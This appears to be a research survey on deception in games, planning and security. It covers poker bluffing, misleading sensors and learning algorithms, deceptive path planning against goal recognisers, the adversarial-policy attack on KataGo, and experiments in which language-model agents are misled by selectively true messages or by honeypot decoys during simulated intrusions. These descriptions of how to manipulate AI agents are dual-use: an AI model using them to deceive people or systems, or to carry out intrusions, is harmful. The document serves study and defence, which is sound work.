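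| Bettor's strategy | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bluffs with half its weak hands | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bluffs with every weak hand | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A caller who calls half the time loses 0.75 a hand whatever the bettor does. Bluffs earn nothing on average against this caller. They help the bettor by making it risky to fold every time, so the caller sometimes calls the bettor's strong hands. Against a bettor who never bluffs, someone who always folded would lose only 0.50 a hand, 0.25 less than someone who calls half the time.

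The guarantee is also limited because equilibrium play has no compelling theoretical justification outside two-player zero-sum games, as Ganzfried (2016) points out in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*. Even within those games, researchers disagree about whether an equilibrium bluff is deceptive. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) classify it as unpredictability rather than deception in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*. The bettor could announce its bluffing rate in advance without losing anything.

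### When an observer should disregard its sensors

The caller's only evidence is the bet. An observer with sensors has more evidence, but its adversary may be able to manipulate what the sensors detect. *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) analyses this problem using an air strike. The deceiver is the defender, who divides three air-defence units between two equally valuable targets and can hide units or leave them in view. The observer is the attacker, who must choose which target to strike. The attacker's loss is 0 if that target has no defences, $c_1$ if it has one unit, $c_2$ if it has two and 1 if it has all three.

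Without sensors, the attacker can only choose at random. The defender concentrates its units at one target if $c_1 + c_2$ is less than 1 and otherwise splits them two and one, so the attacker's expected cost is the larger of $1/2$ and $(c_1+c_2)/2$. Suppose instead that the attacker has sensors but the defender controls exactly what they detect. The defender could hide the pair of units and display the single one, hoping to draw the strike to the stronger target. The attacker responds by still choosing at random, so its expected cost is unchanged. Complete control over the observer's information therefore gives the deceiver no advantage, provided the observer knows about that control.

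In practice, sensors miss some exposed units and find some hidden ones. The attacker should trust them if they are at least as likely to detect something at a target with two hidden units as at a target with one exposed unit. If they detect each exposed unit with probability $v$ and each hidden unit with probability $h$, independently, the condition is

$$1-(1-h)^2 \ge v$$

Take $c_1 = 0.4$ and $c_2 = 0.8$, so that choosing a target at random has an expected cost of 0.6. With $h = 0.4$ and $v = 0.5$, the left-hand side is 0.64 and the sensors pass the test. The attacker should avoid a target where it detects defences, which lowers its expected cost to 0.572 even though the defender is still hiding the pair and displaying the single unit. If $v$ rises to 0.9, the sensors fail. An attacker that still trusted them would have an expected cost of 0.652, so it should ignore them and choose at random.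 At $v = 0.9$, the sensors would pass only if they found at least 68% of hidden units.

Untrustworthy sensors can still help the attacker if deceiving it weakens the defence. To mislead the attacker, the defender has to split its units, and a split defence is weak when $c_1 + c_2$ is below 1. With $c_1 = 0.2$, $c_2 = 0.5$ and the same failing sensors, the attacker should follow them about 35% of the time and ignore them otherwise, which reduces its expected cost from 0.5 to 0.36.

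If the attacker follows these rules, the defender can at most cancel the value of the attacker's sensors. But the rules assume that the attacker knows $h$ and $v$, and the defender has a strong incentive to hide how good its camouflage is. RAID's deception-robust estimation addressed the related problem of how far to discount a sighting that the enemy might have staged.

The observer must also have enough computing power to find the equilibrium. Hespanha's *Application and Value of Deception* describes how a player that looks only a fixed number of moves ahead can be deceived even when nothing is hidden. An opponent that looks further can draw it into a move that seems good within that horizon but proves damaging later. Human players exploited this weakness in early chess programs until faster computers and better evaluation of positions removed the advantage.

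### Learners that an opponent can teach

Equilibrium play gives up easy gains against weak opponents, so many programs adapt to the opponent they face. This lets the opponent choose what the programs learn. Tuomas Sandholm called this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) describes it as a player adopting a particular strategy for a few rounds to trick its opponent and then exploiting the result.

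In the poker game, the bettor can teach the caller to fold without losing anything at first. Against an equilibrium caller, it averages 0.75 whether it bluffs or not, so it can stop bluffing until the caller adapts. Once the caller folds to every bet, the bettor bets every hand and averages 1. If the caller overreacts by calling every bet, the bettor stops bluffing again and still averages 1. Spoofers in financial markets, who place orders they intend to cancel, similarly try to exploit programs that infer demand from the order book.

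Ahmadi and colleagues measure the profit from such teaching as a "deception bonus", the difference between what a player can earn from a planned sequence of actions and what it could earn by announcing its best fixed strategy, which may be randomised, and sticking to it. They study learners that respond to how often the opponent has taken each action. In one of their games, the learner wins 1 if it matches the opponent's action, loses 1 if it picks the other one, and can sit out for a tiny reward. The learner chooses whatever would have done best against the opponent's past actions, and the opponent alternates between its two actions. When one action is ahead in the count, the learner picks it, and the opponent plays the other and wins. When the counts are level, the learner sits out. The opponent wins about half the rounds throughout the game, whereas an announced strategy would earn it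 nothing.

Finding the best possible deception is much harder. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that even approximating it against this type of learner is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games. The learner can still be deceived by an opponent that alternates between two actions, which requires no computation. The paper's dynamic programs find the exact optimum when the learner has a short memory or the game has few actions. The paper also gives a method for approximately optimal deception of a learner whose rule is unknown. Deception gains the opponent nothing in games where one action is best for the learner regardless of what the opponent does.

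Better learning rules reduce the problem. Over time, a "no-regret" learner does about as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight, which in a zero-sum game secures roughly the equilibrium payoff on average. The protection is weaker in other games. Earlier work reviewed by Ahmadi and colleagues showed that an opponent can sometimes earn more against common no-regret learners than by announcing a strategy, although certain other learning rules prevent this.

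Tang, Javed and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, target the way a program explores. Some programs have no model of the game, so they make small test variations to their own action $x$ and measure how their payoff $J$ responds. A deceiver who knows the test signal can add a copy of it, scaled by a factor $a$, to its own action $y$. For small variations, the victim then measures

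$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} + a\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial y}$$

and treats the whole of it as the effect of its own action. By adjusting $a$, the deceiver can steer the victim's choices. Every payoff the victim records is genuine, so checking the data for errors would not reveal the deception.

### Exploiting an opponent safely

A program can learn from its opponent and still limit its losses if what it learns is false. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, designed algorithms whose expected payoff never falls below the equilibrium payoff. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), the central idea in these algorithms is the "gift", a mistake that lowers the opponent's expected payoff even against equilibrium play. The program can then risk what it has gained from gifts to try to exploit the opponent.

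In the poker game, a bettor who fails to bet an unbeatable hand makes a gift of 0.5, because it wins 1 when betting would have averaged 1.5. The caller can then safely fold to every bet for two hands, since each hand risks 0.25 more than equilibrium play would. A deceiver must therefore give up at least as much as it can hope to win back by luring this caller into a mistake. But a bettor who never bluffs makes no gifts, as the 0.75 in the table's middle column shows, so the caller has to keep losing 0.75 a hand, however certain it becomes that the bettor is honest.

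Other methods accept a limited risk. A restricted Nash response assumes that the opponent follows the program's model with some probability and otherwise plays to win. *Safe Equilibrium* notes that this is equivalent to choosing the best response to the model among strategies within a fixed risk limit. A caller that accepts a risk of 0.05 a hand can call 40% of bets instead of 50%, which saves 0.05 against a bettor who never bluffs and loses an extra 0.05 against one who always does.

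The trade-off between exploiting an opponent and becoming exploitable can be much better in larger games. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested the idea in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. Against one opponent with many small flaws, a restricted response captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exploitability of a full best response. Their program starts with equilibrium play and records how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation. It treats a habit as a weakness only when the statistics show that its frequency is more than 10 percentage points from equilibrium, and it assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the data. It then computes a response, calculates the most any opponent could win against it, and uses the response only if that amount is within a set budget. A deceiver can still feed the program a false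 model and make it miss opportunities, but cannot push its expected loss beyond the budget, even if the deceiver knows the program's strategy.

Across 24 scripted opponents, this program gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waited for strong evidence before exploiting an opponent fully. The waiting method never acted against the 12 opponents whose flaws were small and widespread. Another method, which used the same opponent model but switched at random between equilibrium play and a full best response, exceeded the risk budget by a factor of 13.6. The safety check must go through the entire game tree for every candidate strategy, so Li and Huang used only small games. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the program had enough evidence to act.

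Collecting evidence can also mean risking a loss. A poker player who folds does not see whether the bet was a bluff, so a player who has learned to fold must sometimes call just to check. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a risk budget to these exploratory calls as well, so that every strategy the agent uses, including one chosen only to gather information, keeps its worst-case payoff above a set floor.

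In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) limit total risk instead of risk per round. Their algorithm loses at most a constant amount relative to a chosen safe strategy, however long the game lasts. Its shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The result requires the safe strategy to use every action at least occasionally, which the equilibrium caller does. A small, fixed total risk could therefore be enough to profit from the bettor who never bluffs, even though that bettor makes no gifts.

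In games too large to solve, programs have no exact equilibrium to fall back on. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that traditional safety is too strict a standard for such games, because even a strategy that doesn't try to exploit opponents may itself be exploitable. They propose "adaptation safety" as the standard for programs that adapt. However, when a program measures safety against an imperfect baseline, a deceiver can still exploit the baseline's weaknesses.

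## Laboratory tests on goal recognisers and game-playing programs

Theory can show how long a deceptive route should fool a particular recogniser, but not how much deception lengthens the route on a realistic map or whether the route also fools recognisers that work differently. Researchers have measured both in simulation, where they know the deceiver's real goal throughout.

### Routes on game maps

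Masters and Sardina tested their four deceptive routes on 50 problems from two video-game maps, adding three more candidate goals to each problem at random locations. They cut off every path at the radius where deception fails, then checked at several points whether the remaining path was deceptive.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% of the stretch | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
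| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Decoy first, then real goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct to the turning point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% | 74% |
| Same, biased towards the decoy | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| Truthful positions excluded | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The scores of 100% are unsurprising because the routes were designed to fool essentially the same recogniser used in the test. The differences in path length and computing time are more informative. Going to the decoy first made the journey 74% longer than the shortest path, while excluding truthful positions made it only 15% longer. The route that excluded truthful positions took nearly 7,000 times as long to compute as the shortest path, because the planner calculated the probabilities for each position during the search rather than in advance.

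The top row shows that goal recognition is hard even when nobody is hiding anything. A tenth of the way along the stretch, the recogniser failed to identify the real goal on 78% of the shortest paths, so a deceptive route could add little. Near the end, it failed on only 12%. Most of the benefit of deception therefore came late in the stretch, when a traveller on the shortest path would usually have revealed its destination.

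### Blocks, parcels and locked doors

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2023) extended these tests to plans that involve more than movement. In one task a robot stacked lettered blocks into words, in another trucks and aircraft delivered parcels, and in a third an agent collected keys to open locked cells on a grid. Each task had ten problems with three possible goals.

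The tests ran the plans against two recognisers. Mirroring uses a planner to infer goals in a way modelled on human reasoning. The other adds landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point, such as holding the key to a locked cell. The table gives the share of each plan during which the recogniser failed to rank the real goal first.

| Task | Plan | Average cost | Mirroring failed | Mirroring with landmarks failed |
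|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with keys | Cheapest | 6.8 | 72% | 31% |
| Grid with keys | Decoy first | 14.0 | 92% | 83% |
| Blocks | Cheapest | 8.0 | 54% | 33% |
| Blocks | Decoy first | 17.7 | 87% | 79% |
| Parcels | Cheapest | 13.7 | 44% | 40% |
| Parcels | Decoy first | 21.3 | 90% | 91% |

On the grid, using landmarks cut the failure rate by more than half for honest plans, but only from 92% to 83% for decoy-first plans. A recogniser's accuracy on honest behaviour therefore poorly predicts how well it resists deception. The planner deceived both recognisers without querying either, whereas Masters and Sardina's routes relied on knowing the observer's formula.

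Methods that produced lower-cost plans were less reliable. One first achieves the landmarks that the real goal shares with a similar decoy, without completing the decoy. In the parcel task, this raised the average plan cost only to 17.5, and Mirroring's failure rate rose from 44% to 64%. The recogniser that used landmarks still failed 40% of the time, as it did on honest plans. Another method passes through a state from which the average cost of reaching all the possible goals is low. It had almost no effect in the parcel task until the planner left the real goal out of the average, which pulled the plan towards the decoys. The failure rates then rose to 83% and 78%, at a plan cost of 22.9.

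Price and colleagues also proposed a score for deceptive plans that can be calculated without a recogniser. It divides the share of actions that do not belong to any lowest-cost plan for the real goal by the share of the total cost due to deception. In the parcel task, the plan with the best score fooled the recognisers 69% and 54% of the time. The decoy-first plan fooled them much more often but scored lower because it cost more. Because the score measures deception relative to cost, it is probably of little use to a deceiver with a single important secret to keep.

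### Neural-network recognisers

A recogniser can also learn from examples instead of comparing the costs of plans. Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, trained a neural network on 40,000 near-optimal paths to five goals on a fixed map. The simulated vehicle moved at constant speed and could not turn sharply. Their deceiver, Adversarial RRT*, adapts a standard planner that grows a tree of randomly sampled paths and keeps the cheapest. It minimises

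$$\int_{\text{path}} (1 - \alpha D)\, ds$$

where $D$ measures how deceptive the path looks at each point and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters. If $\alpha = 0.6$ and $D = 0.5$, a metre of travel counts as only 0.7 metres, so the planner will accept a detour that keeps $D$ high.

The deceiver calculated $D$ with its own network because it had no access to the observer's. The two networks had the same design but were trained on different sets of 40,000 paths. On ordinary near-optimal paths, the observer picked the right goal 46% of the time, averaged over whole journeys on three maps. When the deceiver tried to make a false goal look likely, accuracy fell to 10%, with paths within 16% of the optimal length. When it tried to keep all the goals equally likely, accuracy fell to about 17%.

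With five goals, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The observer was right about that often on the ambiguous paths and less often on the misleading ones. An opponent that noticed this pattern could therefore do better by ignoring the network.

Nichols and colleagues then measured how the network's errors affected a simulated pirate trying to reach the goal before the cargo vehicle. The pirate started near the middle of the goals and headed for whichever one the network currently rated most likely, updating its choice every second. It arrived first in 47% of runs on ordinary paths, 25% on misleading paths and 26% on ambiguous ones. Both kinds of deception therefore roughly halved the pirate's success rate. Even a badly misled pirate sometimes arrived in time because it started close to all the goals and could change course.

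The method also worked for a simulated drone flying at 90 metres a second over an area 10 kilometres square. Misleading paths reduced the observer's accuracy from 47% to 19% but were 29% longer than optimal. Ambiguous paths reduced it to 27% and were 22% longer. In all these tests, the observer had been trained only on honest paths and was given no sign that a path might be deceptive.

### Deceivers trained by trial and error

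In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The ambiguity and irrationality agents in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* hid their real reward functions from a naive recogniser better than an honest agent did, although those functions still became clearer as the agents took more actions. The irrationality agent deceived more than the ambiguity agent but earned less of its real reward.

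A deceiver trained this way can work on maps it has never seen. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained agents on six small grids, three of 8 by 8 squares and three of 16 by 16. The agents saw only their immediate surroundings and their distances to the real goal and a single decoy. Without further training, they navigated grids of up to 100 by 100 squares and a continuous simulated forest, and behaved more deceptively when they had more time to reach the goal. However, the observer was a fixed mathematical model, so the experiments do not show that the deceiver's skill carries over to new observers.

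In *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) trained agents to be hard to predict. After each episode, a simple decision tree learned to predict the agent's actions, and the agent lost reward in proportion to the tree's accuracy. In a grid world and a pursuit game, agents learned to avoid prediction while still performing well. This is weaker evidence that agents can deceive an observer about their intent, because an opponent that cannot predict the agent's next move may still know where it is going.

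### An observer that learns from every journey

Masters and Sardina (2017) acknowledged that an observer might adapt if it saw the same deceiver repeatedly. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this over 400 consecutive journeys and repeated the whole experiment 100 times with different random seeds. The maps were grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, with large obstacles and five possible goals.

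The observer was a small neural network that received only the traveller's positions. Before the experiment, it learned to recognise goals from honest shortest paths. On each journey, it received the first 40% to 60% of the path and assigned a probability to each goal. Afterwards it received the real goal and the complete path, and updated itself once. The traveller received the probabilities the observer had assigned.

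Cao and colleagues compared an honest traveller with four deceptive ones. Two of the four used existing methods: the ambiguity agent, and a method from *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) that follows its deceptive policy while it is still learning. The third, the "naive" agent, used the observer's latest probabilities to adjust its behaviour after every journey. The fourth, Deceptive Meta Planning, made the same adjustments, but after every second journey it also revised the starting policy, to find one that would still work after both sides had learned from the next few encounters.

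The ambiguity agent did well at first because the observer had seen only honest paths. But it kept to much the same route, and the observer learned to associate its opening moves with the real goal. By the last journey, the observer identified the real goal early for every agent except Deceptive Meta Planning. The naive agent adapted after each journey, but it always planned for the observer it had just faced, while the observer kept learning. Its paths also stayed tightly clustered.

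Deceptive Meta Planning kept the probability of the real goal lower than any other method throughout the 400 journeys, on both sizes of map. Its routes became more varied over time and somewhat longer. When Cao and colleagues had it revise its starting point after every journey, its performance fell to about the level of the naive agent. Very long intervals between revisions also hurt performance, because the revisions came too late.

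In a further test, simulated pirates chased the traveller to whichever goal the observer considered most likely. Pirates and travellers moved at the same speed, and the pirates started at random positions among dense obstacles. Cao and colleagues took the travellers and observers after 50, 200 and 400 journeys, turned off their learning, and ran 100 trials for each combination. Pirates caught every kind of traveller more often as the observer gained experience. They caught travellers using Deceptive Meta Planning least often at all three stages, and the capture rate for these travellers rose most slowly.

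It is less clear why the method works. In Cao and colleagues' proof, the advantage comes from a term in the update that accounts for how the observer will learn from the traveller's path. But to save computation, the program they ran left out second-order terms of the kind the proof relies on. The advantage may have come partly from varying the routes, which makes any single habit harder to learn.

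It is also unclear what the observer learned, because the appendix is inconsistent about whether the real goal was chosen anew for each journey or fixed, along with the start, for the whole experiment. If the goal stayed the same, the observer could have learned the destination without learning anything about how deceivers move. The traveller also received the observer's exact probabilities after every encounter. Few real deceivers would have this information, and Deceptive Meta Planning could not make its adjustments without it.

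### The attack on KataGo

Go is a board game in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, though the program was weak enough for amateurs to beat.

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The attackers could run the network on any position but could not inspect its weights. KataGo did not learn during the games. The attacking program trained by playing KataGo, beginning with earlier, weaker versions, and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. During a game, the attacking program could only make legal moves.

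The first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Under the computer rules in use, this ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack by restricting when KataGo could pass, and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into letting it capture a large group of stones that formed a loop. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% against the original version searching 10 million positions per move.

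The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it unaided. Extra training against such attacks did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the loop attack won 56% of games against a version of KataGo that had received this training.

KataGo misjudged a threat rather than its opponent's intent. Both players in Go openly aim to win, and both can see the whole board. In the earlier example of a program guarding two sites, giving the program the adversary's true target, A, would correct its decision. Giving KataGo the information that its opponent was targeting the loop would presumably have achieved little, because KataGo would still have rated the loop as safe. The error is closer to one about capability, since KataGo underestimated what its opponent could do from that position.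 Fixing it would require better evaluation of the position.

The attack is still relevant to deception about intent, because it shows that average performance is a poor guide to performance against an opponent looking for weaknesses. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and those games rarely produced the positions in which it failed. A goal recogniser trained on honest travellers similarly lacks examples of deceptive ones.

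### Known goals and simulated observers

In the path and planning experiments, the observer had a list of two to five goals that always included the real one. The experimenters also supplied the decoys, so the deceiver never had to discover which goals the observer was considering. Outside the laboratory, either side could get the list wrong.

Most of the deceivers also had detailed information about the observer. Masters and Sardina's planner had the observer's formula, Nichols and colleagues' had a network of the same design trained on the same kind of data, and Cao and colleagues' received the observer's probabilities. Their results are probably closer to a deceiver's best possible performance than to its likely performance against an unfamiliar system. Price and colleagues' decoy-first plans are better evidence of the latter, because they fooled two recognisers that were not used to make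 them.

The simulated worlds were simple too. Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, note that most research on deceptive paths concerns a single agent in a known, unchanging environment. Their planner looks only a few steps ahead, replans as conditions change, and can coordinate several agents. Apart from the pirates, the observers in the path tests only watched, unlike the one that Suttle and colleagues studied. These passive observers could not send a scout, block a road to see how the traveller reacted, or check a second source of information.

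Finally, the path experiments measured honest and deceptive travellers separately, whereas an observer in real use would face a mixture of both. Simulations can show how the observer performs with any given proportion of deceivers, but estimating the true proportion requires evidence about real adversaries.

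## Laboratory tests on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that plans and acts through tools or game moves. Unlike a goal recogniser, it reads its adversary's words as well as observing its moves, so a deceiver can mislead it with a message, a file name or a forged report instead of a detour. It also has no explicit probability model. Masters and Sardina's deceiver could calculate what the observer would infer at every position on a map, but nobody can do this for a language model. If the model has an estimate of its opponent, that estimate is somewhere in the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers have to prompt the model to state its estimate, look for it in those numbers, or guess it from the model's actions, and these methods do not always give the same result.

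### Misleading with true statements

*Which Truths to Tell*, a doctoral dissertation (Starace, May 2026), studied how well an adversary can learn about a language-model agent and then exploit what it has learned. The agents explored a text-based dungeon. Each had one of 36 profiles, made by combining one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons with one of four motivations: gaining wealth, avoiding risk, exploring or being efficient. These agents were the targets of the deception, so the accuracy figures below measure how well the deceiver knew its target.

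In the first stage, Starace collected more than 1.5 million sequences of behaviour from 17,411 games and trained classifiers to identify the profiles. The classifiers got the motivation right 98–100% of the time but the belief system only 49% of the time, because motivation shows directly in an agent's behaviour, while agents with different values often act alike. Evil characters were easier to identify (60–72%) than good ones (18–60%) because they exploited others in distinctive ways. Starace describes the 49% as 18 times better than random guessing, which fits a choice among all 36 profiles. Random guessing among the nine belief systems would be right 11% of the time, so 49% is about four times the rate expected by chance.

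In the second stage, an adversary inferred each agent's profile during play, looked for opportunities on the map and wrote messages to mislead the agent. Over 2,880 games, deception cut the share of high-performing agents from 71.6% to 57.8%. The adversary could therefore lower performance without reliably knowing its target's values, though most agents still performed well. The number of games behind this comparison is unclear. If half of the 2,880 games had involved deception, this drop would have produced a chi-squared statistic of about 60. Starace reports 9.551 (p = 0.002), which suggests a smaller sample or two groups of very different sizes.

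In 88.5% of the successful deceptions, the adversary made true statements and chose what to emphasise. Only 10.5% involved fabricated claims. Starace concludes that fact-checking is ineffective for detecting deception.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a room contains treasure and has a 50% chance of also containing a trap. An honest guide mentions only the treasure if there is no trap, and otherwise gives a warning. A hostile guide mentions only the treasure in either case. An agent that assumes its guide is honest will hear about the treasure and conclude that the room is safe. If half of all guides are hostile, the correct probability of a trap is

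$$P(\text{trap} \mid \text{only treasure mentioned}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A fact-checker would find the treasure and approve the statement every time. Like the guard program misled by a feint, the agent has accurate data but a wrong model of how its adversary behaves.

Checking statements one at a time would therefore have caught only about a tenth of Starace's successful deceptions. A better check would compare each message with what a helpful speaker would have mentioned, but this requires independent knowledge of the situation. The 88.5% is a share of the successes, so it depends on how often the adversary tried each approach and does not show that true statements deceive better than lies.

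Agents can also reject an adversary's advice and still end up where it wanted them. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated a simplified New York where 150 travellers tried to reach destinations and 100 adversaries tried to talk them into passing advertising billboards. All ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the travellers did not know who was an adversary. Sinha and colleagues retrained both sides ten times on records of their own behaviour. In every round, the travellers refused more than 90% of the adversaries' suggestions to go straight to a billboard. Yet even in the travellers' best round, 70.7% of them visited one at some point.

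Sinha and colleagues attribute this to delayed or indirect influence, but their measure counts every visit to a billboard, including any the traveller would have made anyway. Manipulation was also hard to recognise afterwards. Three other language models read records of the journeys, including the travellers' reasoning. They agreed fairly well on how directly a traveller had headed for its destination (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on how much it had resisted manipulation (0.20).

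### Decoys against attacking agents

Most of the 2026 experiments on deceiving language-model agents come from network security, where the agent is an intruder and the defender tries to deceive it. Defenders have long planted honeypots, which are fake systems, and canaries, which are fake files or credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them. The agent has to work out whether an item is real or was planted to mislead it. This task differs from inferring where a moving adversary is heading, so the experiments are better evidence of how agents treat planted information than of how well they recognise goals.

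Early results strongly favoured defenders. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) described planted traps that protected all 11 test machines. Fixed traps seem to have less lasting effect on newer models. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six common tactics on six models and found that, on average, the traps influenced fewer than a fifth of the agent's first 20 steps. As the agents explored, they detected inconsistencies and returned to the real target.

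AgentSnare therefore builds its decoy during the attack. When the agent opens a part of the fake system that does not exist yet, a small language model invents contents to suit what the agent has done so far. A second program records every invented fact and rejects new content that contradicts those facts. In tests, four attacking models each had three attempts at each of 15 web applications. No agent broke into a real application. The agents took 49.9% of their actions inside the decoys, and 89.5% of their claims to have finished the job were based on fake evidence. *AgentTrap* (2026), an early-stage system that also responds to the attacker's progress, had a much smaller effect, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded from 95.8% to 79.2%.

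*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that combined decoys with a copy of the protected application. A language model read the application's source code in advance, predicted which parts an attacker would target, and planned fake pages and credentials. During the attack, ordinary software checked for signs of an intruder, such as the use of a fake credential. Once it identified an intruder, it sent all the intruder's further requests to the copy.

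Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and compromised 20 of the 40 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications that were not used in the design, the defence reduced ARTEX's successes from 15 to none. ARTEX often broke into the copy instead, in 14 of the 40 defended runs and 12 of the 20.

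Across 120 tasks with this defence or an extended version of it, ARTEX also presented a planted secret to its operator as genuine 30 times. In 20 of those cases, it had not broken into anything. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs. The two attackers used different instructions and software as well as different models, so the reason for the difference in results is unclear.

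### Naming a trap and acting on it

In five of those 30 reports, ARTEX identified one item as a decoy but presented another planted item as genuine. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai, had already measured a similar pattern with a questionnaire. According to the company's summary, they showed 21 models 174 extracts from computer systems, such as file listings and server logs, and asked them to mark which lines they would attack and which looked like traps.

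The models attacked 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for human security testers in an earlier study. They were also better than the humans at finding real weaknesses (77.6% against 44%). When a model mentioned a suspected trap in its written reasoning, it went on to attack a trap 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned suspicion in 98% of cases and attacked 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned it in 10% of cases and attacked 68%. Across all the models, recognising traps had almost no correlation with avoiding them.

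Some of this gap may come from how the study counted. In one published example, the model Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as traps but then attacked a third planted line, much as ARTEX recognised one trap and fell for another. In a second example, Claude Opus 4.7 judged a line "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing", so it was taking a gamble and had not necessarily overlooked the trap.

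Whether such a gamble makes sense depends on how much the attacker loses by being caught. Suppose the attacker gains 10 points by using a genuine credential and loses 1 by using a fake. Trying the credential is then worthwhile unless the attacker is more than 91% sure that it is fake. If being caught loses the attacker 10 points, the limit falls to 50%. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory. A model that marked a trap therefore faced no later consequences. The study shows that stated suspicion does not predict what a model will mark, but it does not show that an agent would take the same risk when an alarm could end its attack.

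The same limitation affects the study's finding that decoys in an extract reduced the human testers' attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but had no significant effect on the models. A model could mark both the decoy and the real weakness in one answer, whereas in a live attack each decoy takes time to investigate. In the experiments with time limits, decoys did keep agents from real targets.

### What decoys add to ordinary security

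The effect of a decoy also depends on what else protects the system. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, November 2026), a small study, separated the effect of decoys from that of other protections by using a mock database with a deliberate flaw, a page that leaked the real access key. In a first trial, an agent with 9.7 billion parameters ignored all the decoys alongside this page, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. It did the same in both decoy arrangements, each run once.

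For the main experiment, Ghifiardi used a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, told it where the leaking page was and ran 20 sessions under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page gives out a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented every theft, and the decoy added a way to detect attacks. Ghifiardi concludes that a decoy has to be in the attacker's path, not beside it. But the agent that ignored the decoys and the one that took the bait were different models with different tasks, so placement alone may not explain why they behaved differently. With the leak gone, there were no thefts left for a decoy to prevent, so the experiment cannot show whether decoys would prevent thefts from a system with flaws its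 owner has not found, which is where they would be most useful.

Roh and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary blocking. Their software typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, and refusing its requests from then on might have protected the applications just as well. Decoys and fake pages did help to expose ARTEX, in 14 of the 31 valid runs on the first set of applications. In the other 17, an attack on one of the predicted weak spots exposed it.

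Detection is also the most consistent benefit across the studies. Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys for cloud networks, reported in June on 951 attacks by ten models. The agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator privileges. In 95.9% of the attacks, a canary alerted the defender before the agent did serious damage, with a median warning of 8 minutes.

Such an alarm assumes that legitimate users leave decoys alone, which may not hold when those users are also language models. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched a fake one, chose it over the correct one, and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends brief, reversible penalties.

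### Suspicion and the newest models

*Rouxii* (2026) found that briefing agents on deception made them much better at recognising decoys, but suspicion can also lead an agent to reject real opportunities. hrbrmstr notes that in an earlier Tracebit experiment, just telling agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, with a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7. Tests should therefore report both how often agents recognise decoys and how often they mistake real targets for decoys.

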